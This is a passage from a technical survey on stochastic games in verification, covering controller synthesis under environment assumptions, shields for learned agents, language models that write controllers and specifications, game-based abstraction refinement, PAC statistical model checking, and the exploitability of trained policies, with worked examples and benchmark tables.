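A related fault appears when an assumption fails for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the formula is true whatever the system does, so the synthesised controller may stop serving all of them.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

| Repair | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
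| Role-swap test | The environment must be able to meet its assumptions whatever the controller does | One more game to solve, and many useful specifications fail |
| Non-conflicting strategy | After every history, the environment can still meet its assumptions | Quadratic in the number of states, like ordinary GR(1) |
| Non-conflicting and robust strategy | The controller also meets as many guarantees as it can when assumptions fail | Doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees |
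| Library of strategies | The controller learns which assumptions hold and adapts | Exponentially less than the combined strategy, but convergence needs a non-adversarial environment |

The maze fails the role-swap test because the robot can block the obstacle, even though it doesn't need to. Majumdar and colleagues compute a non-conflicting strategy for the maze, in which the robot waits and lets the obstacle pass. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) shows the designer the positions from which a controller can force an assumption to fail, and leaves the decision to the designer.

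*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a program that computes a library of strategies before deployment. Its example is a vacuum cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The library contains a non-conflicting strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, so ten doors need 1,024 strategies. While the robot runs, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on those estimates. If one door stays shut, the robot almost surely settles on the best strategy for the remaining doors. In all the paper's benchmarks, this took at most a few hundred steps.

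The proof requires that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block them, and that the time between openings has a limit. Someone who keeps a door shut because the robot is nearby could violate the first condition.

### How much should a designer assume?

Rosner argued in 1988 that a controller should satisfy its specification in all possible environments, including adversarial ones. Such a guarantee requires no knowledge of the environment and stays valid if another component changes, but often no controller can provide it. For example, suppose we assume that every door in the vacuum robot's building opens infinitely often. An adversary can satisfy this assumption and still close each door whenever the robot approaches, so the robot never gets through.

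Bloem and colleagues argue that the adversarial view is a poor fit for large systems, where a component's environment consists mostly of other components that should cooperate with it. They compared eleven approaches and found that none achieved all four of their goals: being correct, doing well when assumptions fail, trying even when success is uncertain, and cooperating with the environment.

Assumptions about the environment may be false, and a false assumption can leave the controller with no guarantee. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions that involve physical parts or human operators. If the designer has data, the model can instead describe the environment's behaviour with estimated probabilities, but those can be wrong too.

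The form of an assumption determines how easily a monitor can check it. A monitor can detect a violation of "fewer than 100 planes arrive at once" as soon as it happens, but it can never rule out "steps without a cancellation keep recurring", because another such step might still come. Krishna and colleagues' monitors therefore report a likelihood, which converges to the right answer if the time between occurrences has a limit, or at least grows more slowly than exponentially.

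A designer can make the arbiter's assumption checkable by adding a deadline, for example that at least one step in every 100 has no cancellation. The arbiter can then answer every request within 101 steps. The new assumption is stronger, though, so it is more likely to be false.

### Shields for learned agents

A trained agent may be too complicated to synthesise from a formula. A shield is a small program that monitors the agent's proposed actions and overrides those that could violate a specification. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea to runtime monitoring of programs and to the supervision of feedback controllers. In 2018, researchers combined shields with deep reinforcement learning.

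To build a typical shield, a program solves a safety game on a simplified model of the environment. The shield then allows any action after which the agent can still avoid harm, whatever the environment does. Only the shield and the environment model need verification, not the agent.

Suppose a robot and a visitor take turns moving in a corridor, and the shield assumes that the visitor moves at most one cell per turn. The shield keeps the robot out of the visitor's cell, the cells on either side, and dead ends where the visitor could trap it. If the visitor runs two cells, the robot and visitor may collide. A shield that allows for running visitors blocks five cells instead of three, and in a narrow building it may stop the robot from ever reaching its goal.

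*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier shields for relying on a fixed model of the environment that is assumed to be correct. Its shields use assumptions written in GR(1), detect violations while the agent runs, and repair the specification through logic-based learning. In tests on a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, the agents obeyed the specification and earned close to the highest possible reward even as the environment changed. Because repair begins only after a violation, it cannot prevent harm caused by the first one.

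### Language models that write controllers and specifications

The doubly exponential bound is for the worst case, but tools solve many practical specifications. In the LTL track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, with a limit of one hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each. SemML, which uses machine learning to guide its search, solved 1,295.

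*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested language models on the same problems. Given a specification, a model writes a circuit for the controller or, if it concludes that none exists, a circuit for the environment that serves as a counterstrategy. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, then verifies the circuit or returns a run on which it fails. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems on the first attempt, 752 of them by finding a counterstrategy, and 1,467 after up to two rounds of corrections. Without reasoning before its answer, it solved only 123. The language models and the competition tools did not have the same computing resources, but the model checker verified every solution. This approach works because checking a proposed circuit doesn't require solving the whole game.

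Language models can also help when a specification is missing or wrong. *INPROVF* (2025) uses them to repair robot controllers after the environment violates an assumption. Earlier methods added further assumptions or gave the robot new skills.

*Natural Synthesis* also had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate 57 plain-English descriptions into formal specifications. On average over three runs, 9.3 translations were provably equivalent to the human-written specifications, and 8.7 were provably different. Another 12.7 still contained syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check timed out on the rest. A different translation isn't necessarily wrong, because the descriptions can be ambiguous.

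When the model then built circuits from its own translations, the model checker verified an average of 33.7 circuits against those translations, but only 25.7 of these against the human-written specifications as well. For the other eight, the designer would have a proof that the circuit satisfies the translated formula, but not that it does what the person who wrote the description wanted.

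## Replacing a huge model by a small game

Even a correct specification is hard to check if the model has more states than a computer can store. Many of those states usually differ only in details that hardly matter, so a program can group them into blocks and analyse the blocks. Grouping discards the information about which state in a block the model is in, and a second player's choices can stand for that missing information. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) introduced this method, which turns a large MDP, which has no opponent, into a much smaller simple stochastic game.

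### Building the game

The agent makes the choices of the original model. The other player, here called the chooser, decides which state in the current block is the real one. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the states into blocks, and give the goal a block of its own.
2. For each option in each state, add up the probabilities of landing in each block. If an option leads to two states of the same block with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, it leads to that block with probability 0.5.
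3. List each state's options in this simplified form. States in the same block with identical lists become a single vertex.
4. Let the chooser pick a list at the current block, let the agent pick an option from it, and draw the next block at random.

For example, take a model with six states. Two are success and failure, and the other four are positions of a robot:

| State | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5, or walk to state 3 |
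| 2 | take the same gamble, or walk to state 4 |
| 3 | try a door, which succeeds with probability 0.8 |
| 4 | try a door, which succeeds with probability 0.6 |

The robot's best choice is to walk to the door, so its highest probability of success is 0.8 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 2.

Merging the four positions into one block, *B*, leaves three blocks, counting success and failure. States 1 and 2 have the same list, "gamble or stay in *B*", because both doors are in *B*. The chooser therefore has three lists to pick from.

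If the chooser hinders the agent, it picks the list of states 1 and 2 every time. If the agent walks, it returns to *B* and gets the same list, so it never reaches a door. The agent's best option is the gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.5. The chooser can't lower this further, since a door would give the agent at least 0.6. If the chooser helps instead, it picks state 3, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. The true maximum from each of the four positions is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8.

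The original model has no loops, but the small game has one, so a program that solves the game needs a reliable rule for when to stop. In *Towards Abstraction-based Probabilistic Program Analysis*, Szekeres and Majzik point out that the usual rule can also spoil the later splitting of blocks, which relies on the program's results. They use bounded value iteration instead.

### Why helping and hindering give bounds

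Imagine a truthful chooser, who always picks the robot's actual state. The game then runs exactly like the original model. (The chooser sees only blocks and past choices, but it can pick each list with the probability that the list is the true one, given what has happened so far.)

The agent's best strategy against a hindering chooser guarantees 0.5 against every chooser, including the truthful one. The robot can therefore use the same strategy in the original model and succeed with probability at least 0.5. For the upper bound, take the best strategy in the original model and pair it with the truthful chooser. This is one way for the two players to cooperate, so it cannot do better than the best cooperation. If $\sigma$ is the agent's strategy and $\kappa$ the chooser's, the true maximum $p_{\max}$ satisfies

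$$\sup_\sigma\inf_\kappa P(\sigma,\kappa)\;\le\;p_{\max}\;\le\;\sup_\sigma\sup_\kappa P(\sigma,\kappa).$$

If the choices in the original model belong to a hostile environment, the minimum matters instead:

$$\inf_\tau\inf_\kappa P(\tau,\kappa)\;\le\;p_{\min}\;\le\;\sup_\kappa\inf_\tau P(\tau,\kappa),$$

where $\tau$ is the environment's strategy. In the example, these bounds are 0 and 0.8, and the true minimum from state 1 is 0.5.

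The original model can also be a game. In this case, *Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2018) builds a lower and an upper game, and the original game's value lies between the values of these two.

Wachter and Zhang prove in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* that no valid method that stores one number per block can give tighter bounds than these for a given set of blocks.

### Splitting blocks until the bounds meet

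If the bounds are too far apart, the chooser must have picked different lists when helping than when hindering in at least one block. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) uses this fact to decide where to split. In the example, the hindering chooser picks states 1 and 2, and the helping chooser picks state 3, so the program splits *B* into {1, 2}, {3} and the remainder, {4}.

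States 1 and 2 now have different lists, because one leads to {3} and the other to {4}. The chooser can still pick which of them is the real state, but it can no longer send the agent round in a loop. The bounds for {1, 2} are 0.6 and 0.8. Splitting {1, 2} into separate states gives the exact answers.

The splits have now turned the small game back into the original model. If both doors had succeeded with probability 0.8, the bounds would have met after the first split, with 1 and 2 still in one block and 3 and 4 in another. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.2 can also stop after the first split.

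Kattenbelt and colleagues describe a second way of splitting, which uses all the chooser's optimal picks instead of one for each bound. It usually leads to fewer blocks because it is less likely to separate states that belong together.

Each round makes the blocks strictly smaller, so the process must end if the model is finite. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own block. The process can also end for an infinite model if its states fall into finitely many groups with equivalent behaviour and the initial blocks don't split any of them. Without such groups, the splitting may go on forever.

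Often the process ends long before separating all the states. Wachter and Zhang give the example of a program that first sets a counter to either 1,000 or 2. At each step it lowers the counter by one with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. It succeeds if the counter reaches 0, so the highest probability of success is $0.3^2=0.09$. If the blocks record only whether the counter is at least 1, the bounds are 0 and 0.3. Splitting at 2 lowers the upper bound to 0.09. Splitting at 3 makes both bounds 0.09, because any counter of 3 or more succeeds with probability at most 0.027. The final game has nine blocks, while the program has about 2,000 reachable states.

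Continuous models need splitting too. In *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014), the blocks are regions of space, and solving the game shows which regions are still undecided and need to be split.

### Merging the choices, or changing their order

A simpler method gives both kinds of choice to one player, so that the small model is an MDP. Its minimum and maximum enclose both the true minimum and the true maximum, but don't provide separate bounds for each. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a small example with a true minimum of 15/19 (about 0.79) and a true maximum of 18/19 (about 0.95). The game places the minimum between 0.7 and 0.889 and the maximum between 0.889 and 1. The MDP gives only the range 0.7 to 1 for both.

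Building the game can take a lot of computation, however. With $k$ options there can be up to $2^k$ lists, and to construct them the program must work out which options occur together in the same state. Wachter and Zhang avoid this by reversing the order of the choices. The agent first picks a command from a menu of those available somewhere in the block, and the chooser then picks the state in which to carry it out. The number of menu entries is at most the number of blocks times the number of commands, and the program can analyse each command separately. Wachter and Zhang called this parallel abstraction, but it is now usually called a menu-based game.

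A helping chooser does equally well in either order. A hindering chooser gains from moving second, because it can pick a state where the agent's command is unavailable, which counts as a failure. The lower bound on the maximum can therefore be worse than in the original construction. For the robot in state 1, the three methods give these bounds on the highest probability of success:

| Blocks besides success and failure | Merged into an MDP | Menu-based game | Original game |
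|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The interval from merging never closes, because 0.5 and 0.8 are the true minimum and maximum from state 1.

Wachter and Zhang added menu-based games to their tool PASS, which had previously merged the choices. On four network problems, the old version had found correct upper bounds, but its lower bounds were all 0. The new version brought the two bounds within $10^{-6}$ of each other and was faster on all four, taking 5 to 115 seconds instead of 11 to 306. *MeGARA* (2014) extends menu-based games to models in which the time between events is also random. In *Modal Stochastic Games*, Katoen and Sher refine the two players' vertices separately, using nested loops.

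### How much smaller the games are

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their construction on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. The device picks an address at random, sends four messages to check whether it is in use, and keeps the address if no reply arrives. Messages can get lost, so the device may keep an address that is already in use. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, the model has 838,905 states and the game has 881 blocks. The number of blocks doesn't depend on the number of addresses, because the game records only whether an address is free or taken.

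The lowest probability that the device ends up with a free address is 0.99998722, and the game bounds it between 0.99993776 and 0.99999984. These bounds are close together, but they are loose relative to the small probability of failure. The lower bound allows about 62 failures in a million, while the true worst case is about 13.

In that test, people had chosen the blocks by hand. Kattenbelt and colleagues automated the choice, starting from three blocks (the initial states, the goal and everything else) and splitting them until the bounds at the initial states differed by less than 0.01 per cent. The table shows the largest model of each kind, with the faster or more compact way of splitting. It also compares the total time with that of checking the full model in PRISM.

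| Model | States | Final blocks | Rounds | Time with splitting (s) | Time for the full model (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 855 | 128 | 3,300 | 270 |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 406 | 4,625 | 90 |
| Shared cable (CSMA/CD) | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 267 | 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 203 | 833 | 25 |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 1,027 | 34,133 | 14,956 |

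The games are far smaller than the models, but checking the full model was faster every time. The prototype built the full model before compressing it, so it could not save the time needed to build it. For Zeroconf, constructing the games took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, and solving them took seven. Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues note in *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems* that abstraction can save little time if it comes after the full model has been built. The results show that small games can be accurate, but a practical tool has to construct them directly from a description of the system. The model checker Storm also includes a game-based splitting loop, which *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes.

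### From programs to small games

In *Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues build the game directly from a C program. Each block contains the states that share a position in the program and the answers to some yes-or-no questions about its variables, such as "is the counter 0?". A logic solver computes how each instruction can change the answers, so there is no need to list the program's states.

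To split a block, the tool finds an instruction after which the answer to some question differs between the helping and hindering choosers. It then works out what must be true before the instruction for the answer to be yes, and adds that as a new question. For example, suppose a program sends up to two messages, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and stops after a failure. The highest probability of a failure is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. If the only questions are whether a message has failed and whether the number left to send is 0, the bounds are 0.1 and 1. The instruction that lowers this number by one leads to the new question "is the number 1?", which raises the lower bound to 0.19. Another round lowers the upper bound to 0.19 as well.

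The tool checked two real network programs of about 1,000 lines each, one that tests connections (ping) and one that transfers files (TFTP). PRISM could not handle either. The table gives the fastest run for each property, with bounds within 0.01 per cent of each other.

| Program | Property | Questions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ping | highest probability of receiving no reply | 33 | 15.5 |
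| ping | highest probability of connecting after two requests, with packet loss | 45 | 87.2 |
| TFTP | highest probability of establishing a write request | 39 | 57.8 |
| TFTP | highest probability of transferring some data | 51 | 96.5 |

The method is not guaranteed to find the questions it needs, and it can waste time on blocks that the program never reaches. For the second ping property, always splitting the block with the widest bounds took more than an hour because the tool kept choosing unreachable blocks. Splitting the block nearest the start instead took 87 seconds.

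*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) allows blocks to be defined by descriptions of sets of states other than yes-or-no questions, and obtains all four bounds from games on the same graph. Szekeres and Majzik let blocks record the exact values of some variables, and prove that the bounds stay valid even if the program's possible moves are calculated only approximately.

### What changes with a neural policy

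A neural network that controls a robot can also be part of the model, but it is hard to tell where its decisions change. Suppose a block contains every position in which a visitor is two to three metres away. If an analysis of the network cannot rule out either braking or continuing there, the chooser must be able to pick either, even if the real network always brakes. The bounds are valid as long as the block includes every action the network can take there, and adding impossible actions only makes the bounds wider.

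Once the policy is fixed, the only choices left in the original model are the environment's. For a worst-case guarantee, the environment and the chooser both try to make the robot fail, so a single player can make all their choices and the lower bound requires only an MDP. The upper bound requires a game because the chooser helps the robot against the environment. If the company has promised 0.98 and the bounds are 0.90 and 0.95, the promise is false. If the bounds are 0.90 and 0.99, the blocks are too coarse to decide, and the program has to split them further.

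## Guarantees when transition probabilities are unknown

The methods described so far need the exact probability of every random move. Engineers don't know exactly how often a real robot's wheels slip, so they have to estimate such probabilities from test runs, and an unlucky series of runs can make the estimates inaccurate. Statistical model checking uses the runs to compute bounds on the value that are wrong only with a small, chosen probability.

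### Probably approximately correct

Let $V$ be the value at the starting vertex. An algorithm gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee if, for an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ that the user chooses, it returns a number $v$ with

$$\Pr\bigl(|v-V|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge1-\delta.$$

This probability is over the random sampling, not the agent's later play. If $\delta=0.05$, at most one analysis in 20, on average, is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Even when the analysis is right, a robot with a value of 0.98 can fail twice in a hundred crossings.

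Sampling can never confirm a promised value that exactly equals the game's true value. If a company promises 1/2 at *a* in the example game, more runs may narrow the interval to between 0.499 and 0.501, but they cannot rule out a value slightly below 1/2.

### From counts to bounds on the value

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first algorithm of this kind for stochastic games. It repeats three steps:

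1. Simulate plays from the starting vertex, and count how often each move leads to each successor.
2. Turn the counts into a cautious estimate of every transition probability.
3. Run bounded value iteration with these estimates. Stop if the bounds are close enough at the start. Otherwise simulate more plays, choosing the moves that look best under the current bounds.

Suppose a move has led to vertex $w$ in $k$ of $n$ tries. The cautious estimate is

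$$\hat p(w)=\max\left(0,\ \frac kn-c\right),\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{2n}}.$$

By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, this estimate exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most $\delta_T$. The estimates for all successors add up to less than 1. The algorithm treats the missing probability as certain failure when it computes the lower bound $L$, and as certain success when it computes the upper bound $U$:

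$$L=\sum_w\hat p(w)L(w),\qquad U=\sum_w\hat p(w)U(w)+\Bigl(1-\sum_w\hat p(w)\Bigr).$$

For instance, suppose a fair gamble has succeeded once and failed four times. With $\delta_T=0.1$, $c$ is about 0.48, so the estimate is 0 for success and 0.32 for failure, which lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.68. After 500 tries, $c$ is below 0.05 and the interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. A method from 2014 would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

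The bounds on the value are correct if every estimate is correct, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ among the transitions. The number of transitions may be unknown, but if none has a probability below $p_{\min}$, each move has at most $1/p_{\min}$ successors. With $A$ moves in the explored part of the game, each transition gets a share of $p_{\min}/A$. The algorithm also divides $\delta$ among the rounds, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on.

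### How many tries one gamble needs

The value at *a* in the example game equals the success probability of the gamble there. Suppose we want to know this probability to within 0.01, with $\delta=0.05$. The estimate can be too high or too low, so Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln40}{0.0002}\approx18{,}445.$$

The algorithm needs more tries because it divides $\delta$ among all transitions. The game has eight moves, counting one at each sink, and its smallest probability is 1/4. In the first round, each transition gets $\delta_T=0.025\cdot\frac14/8\approx0.00078$, and reaching $c=0.01$ takes 35,774 tries. Reducing the failure probability to 1/64 less than doubles the number of tries, while a tenfold gain in precision multiplies it by 100.

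| Permitted error | Gamble alone, Hoeffding | Gamble alone, Clopper–Pearson | Gamble within the game, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | about 400 | 1,431 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | about 9,700 | 35,774 |
| 0.001 | 1.84 million | about 0.96 million | 3.58 million |

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval as one of two replacements for Hoeffding's inequality. The interval, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution of the number of successes directly.

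The other gamble in the example needs fewer tries. As soon as its lower bound exceeds that of the gamble at *a*, the algorithm detects that the environment does better by sending play back and deflates the upper bounds at *a* and *e*.

Small errors in the probabilities can also add up to a large error in the value. In the 41-state chain on which PRISM failed, a token needs 19 heads in a row to get through either arm. If we know the probability of heads at each vertex only to within 0.01, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.95.

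### Why the smallest probability matters

Without further knowledge of the transition probabilities, no finite number of tries can give a PAC guarantee for a goal without a deadline. Suppose the agent has a single move, which has returned it to the same vertex a million times. The agent's chance of eventually reaching the goal is 0 if the move always returns, but 1 if the move leads to the goal with probability one in a billion. Even in the second case, a million tries would all miss the goal 99.9 per cent of the time. With a deadline of 1,000 moves, the agent's chance of success differs between the two cases by at most one in a million.

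A known lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the non-zero probabilities solves the problem. The chance of overlooking an exit in $n$ tries is then at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, so the algorithm can treat a set of vertices as an end component after trying each move that seems to stay inside it

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta_T}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

times. In the example game, with $p_{\min}=1/4$, this takes 25 tries per move. If we could only say that no probability is below 0.001, it would take 12,670, and for one in a million about 19.6 million.

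Ashok and colleagues consider knowing $p_{\min}$ a light assumption in many applications. For example, chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can extract $p_{\min}$ from a model written in PRISM's language. A bound is harder to justify for a device's error rate, because engineers may know which errors can occur but not how rare they are.

The graph may be known even when the transition probabilities are not. The algorithm needs only the number of successors of each move. It can then wait until it has seen them all, and recognise an end component without statistics. The bounds also become tighter, because the algorithm can assign any probability left over by its estimates to the worst or best actual successor, instead of counting it as certain failure or success.

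### Results on benchmark games

Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 problems from 11 MDPs and four games. They ran it ten times on each problem, for 30 minutes per run, with 10,000 simulated plays per round. The table gives the final distance between the bounds for all the games and two of the MDPs.

| Model | States | Width, graph known | Width, only $p_{\min}$ known |
|---|---|---|---|
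| cdmsn (game) | 1,240 | 0 | 0.859 |
| cloud-5 (game) | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |
| team-form-3 (game) | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |
| mdsm, first property (game) | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| mdsm, second property (game) | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Randomised consensus (MDP) | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Zeroconf (MDP) | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |

The width fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems when the algorithm was given the graph. When it was given only $p_{\min}$, the width fell below 0.1 on six problems, and the algorithm learned nothing on five. This was still a large improvement on the 2014 method, which would have needed about $10^{338}$ steps before its first update on the consensus model.

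When the graph was known, eight of the widths were exactly 0. Sampling alone cannot achieve this. It happens only if the graph determines that the value is 0 or 1, whatever the transition probabilities are, so half of the problems hardly test the statistical part of the method.

### Looking at the data more than once

A confidence interval is normally valid for a number of samples fixed in advance. An algorithm that alternates between sampling and checking its interval has several chances to be wrong, and it stops when the result looks good. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that most published algorithms use the full error probability $\delta$ at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs. The 2019 algorithm avoids this by halving $\delta$ each round, although its original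 code had a bug in that step. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues found no program based on it that failed consistently in practice.

Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Imagine a gambler who bets on every try at odds that would be fair if the success probability were $q$. If it really is $q$, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the stake by $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. We can therefore rule out every $q$ at which the stake has grown more than that. For a gambler who initially considers all probabilities equally likely, the stake after $k$ successes in $n$ tries has grown by a factor of

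$$M(q)=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

After 50 successes in 100 tries, with $\delta=0.05$, this gives the interval from 0.345 to 0.655. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.364 to 0.636, but that interval is valid only if we decided in advance to compute it once, after exactly 100 tries.

The best new method applies such a test to all successors of a move together and bounds their average value without estimating each probability. On a set of MDPs, it needed 1.3 times as many samples on average as the best method for each model, while the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many.

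Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using the graph's structure. If a move has two successors, one estimate determines both probabilities. Many other probabilities don't affect the value, such as those at vertices where the agent can move straight to the goal. On the Zeroconf protocol, their method needed 112 samples to reach the precision that the older technique reached with 8,880, but on FireWire it saved only about half the samples.

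Both groups tested their methods only on MDPs. Better estimates of a single lottery also help in games. Meggendorfer and colleagues also ignore the probabilities inside an end component, but this shortcut is safe only if all the component's vertices have the same value, which is true in MDPs but need not hold in games. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) takes a decentralised approach to learning in games.

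### Discounted rewards and temporal logic

Discounting removes the need for $p_{\min}$, because whatever happens very late hardly counts. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* (2019) assumes that the learner can try any move at any vertex as often as it likes, without first having to reach that vertex. According to *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game* (2020), its algorithm needs about

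$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\lambda)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for errors up to 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions at each and $\lambda$ the discount factor. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even for MDPs.

With 100 states, two actions at each and rewards between 0 and 1, reducing the error to one per cent of the largest possible total reward takes about 20 million samples for $\lambda=0.9$ and 200 million for $\lambda=0.99$. The formula is not useful for undiscounted games, because the standard stopping probability, which is $2^{-45}$ for a game with five vertices, would make the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^3$ about $4\times10^{40}$.

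*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a PAC guarantee for a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) is possible in an unrestricted MDP if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. This condition holds for "reach the ward within 100 steps" but not for "eventually reach the ward".

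Learning algorithms for other goals therefore need extra information. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) use a finite time horizon, and the number of samples grows polynomially with it. But Ashok and colleagues point out that the horizon Fu and Topcu's method needs can be exponential in the size of the MDP and is at least as hard to compute as the value.

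*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adds a single parameter instead, but Kueffner and colleagues list its proof among those that reuse $\delta$. For long-run averages, *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) needs only $p_{\min}$. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) studies how a controller can learn to meet LTL goals against an adversarial environment.

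### An environment that behaves differently after the test

A PAC guarantee accounts for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative, but not for an adversary that withholds its best moves until testing ends. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume either that the tester can choose the environment's moves during sampling or that the environment plays fairly.

Suppose a tester can only watch the environment in the example game, and the environment always sends play from *e* to the 3/4 gamble. If the tester knows that *e* has a second move, the algorithm assumes nothing about where that move leads, and the interval at *a* stays wide but correct, at about 0.5 to 0.75. If the tester doesn't know about the move, the analysis gives 3/4, and an agent that always moves to *e* can later fail every time. More samples of the same behaviour would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

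If a modeller treats hospital visitors' movements as random and estimates the probabilities from a month of observations, the guarantee applies to people who move as those visitors did, but not to someone who deliberately blocks the robot.

The tester must also observe the exact state, and the simulated plays must include failures. A robot that learns in a real corridor may have to hit people before the tester can estimate how often it does so. A simulator avoids these collisions, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's probabilities.

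Finally, the probabilities must stay the same. If a gamble succeeds half the time on a dry floor and 40 per cent of the time on a wet one, estimates made on the dry floor do not apply to the wet one. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

An engineer who expects such changes can put a range of probabilities into the model and let an adversary choose any value in that range. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) adds uncertain probabilities to turn-based games, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* adds them to games with simultaneous moves, with an implementation in PRISM-games. If the gamble at *a* can succeed with any probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the agent's guarantee there falls to 0.4, but it also covers wet days.

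## Testing and certifying a trained agent against its worst opponent

A developer who has trained an agent already has a strategy, usually stored in a neural network, and wants to know how badly it can do. In a small model, finding the worst case is easier than solving the game, because only the opponent still has choices to make. For large models, developers mostly train attackers and measure how much damage the attackers do. This can expose a weakness but can't show that none is left.

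### A good training score and a worthless guarantee

Suppose developers train an agent on the example game in a simulator where the environment never sends play back from *e*. Moving to *e* succeeds in this simulator with probability 3/4, while the gamble at *a* succeeds with probability 1/2, so the agent learns to move to *e*.

Once the agent's policy is fixed, choosing the environment's best response is an MDP, which linear programming solves in polynomial time if we can list the states. If the policy randomises, the agent's choices become chance moves in that MDP. The environment's best response here is to send play back every time, so the agent never succeeds.

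The exploitability of a policy $\sigma$ is the distance between its worst case and the value $v$ of the game:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma)=v-\inf_\tau P(\sigma,\tau).$$

For this agent it is $1/2-0=1/2$, the highest possible in this game.

Many trained policies randomise. In the original game, an agent that moves to *e* with probability 0.99 still has exploitability 0, because the environment can only delay the gamble. Delay is costly in the stopping version, where play ends in failure with probability 0.01 before each move out of *a* or *e*:

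| Chance of moving to *e* | Success in the simulator | Success in the worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.420 | 0.075 |
| 0.99 | 0.733 | 0.167 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 0.735 | 0 | 0.495 |

Going from 0.9 to 1 improves the simulator score by less than 0.03 but removes the guarantee. A developer who watches only that score would see an improvement and keep training.

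### Where the exact calculation breaks down

The linear program needs the agent's move in every state, which means running the network once per state. The hospital corridor with ten visitors had up to $10^{22}$ states, so this could take about 300 million years at a million evaluations per second.

Memory multiplies the number of states further. A recurrent network that carries 256 numbers of 32 bits each from one step to the next has up to $2^{8192}$ memory states.

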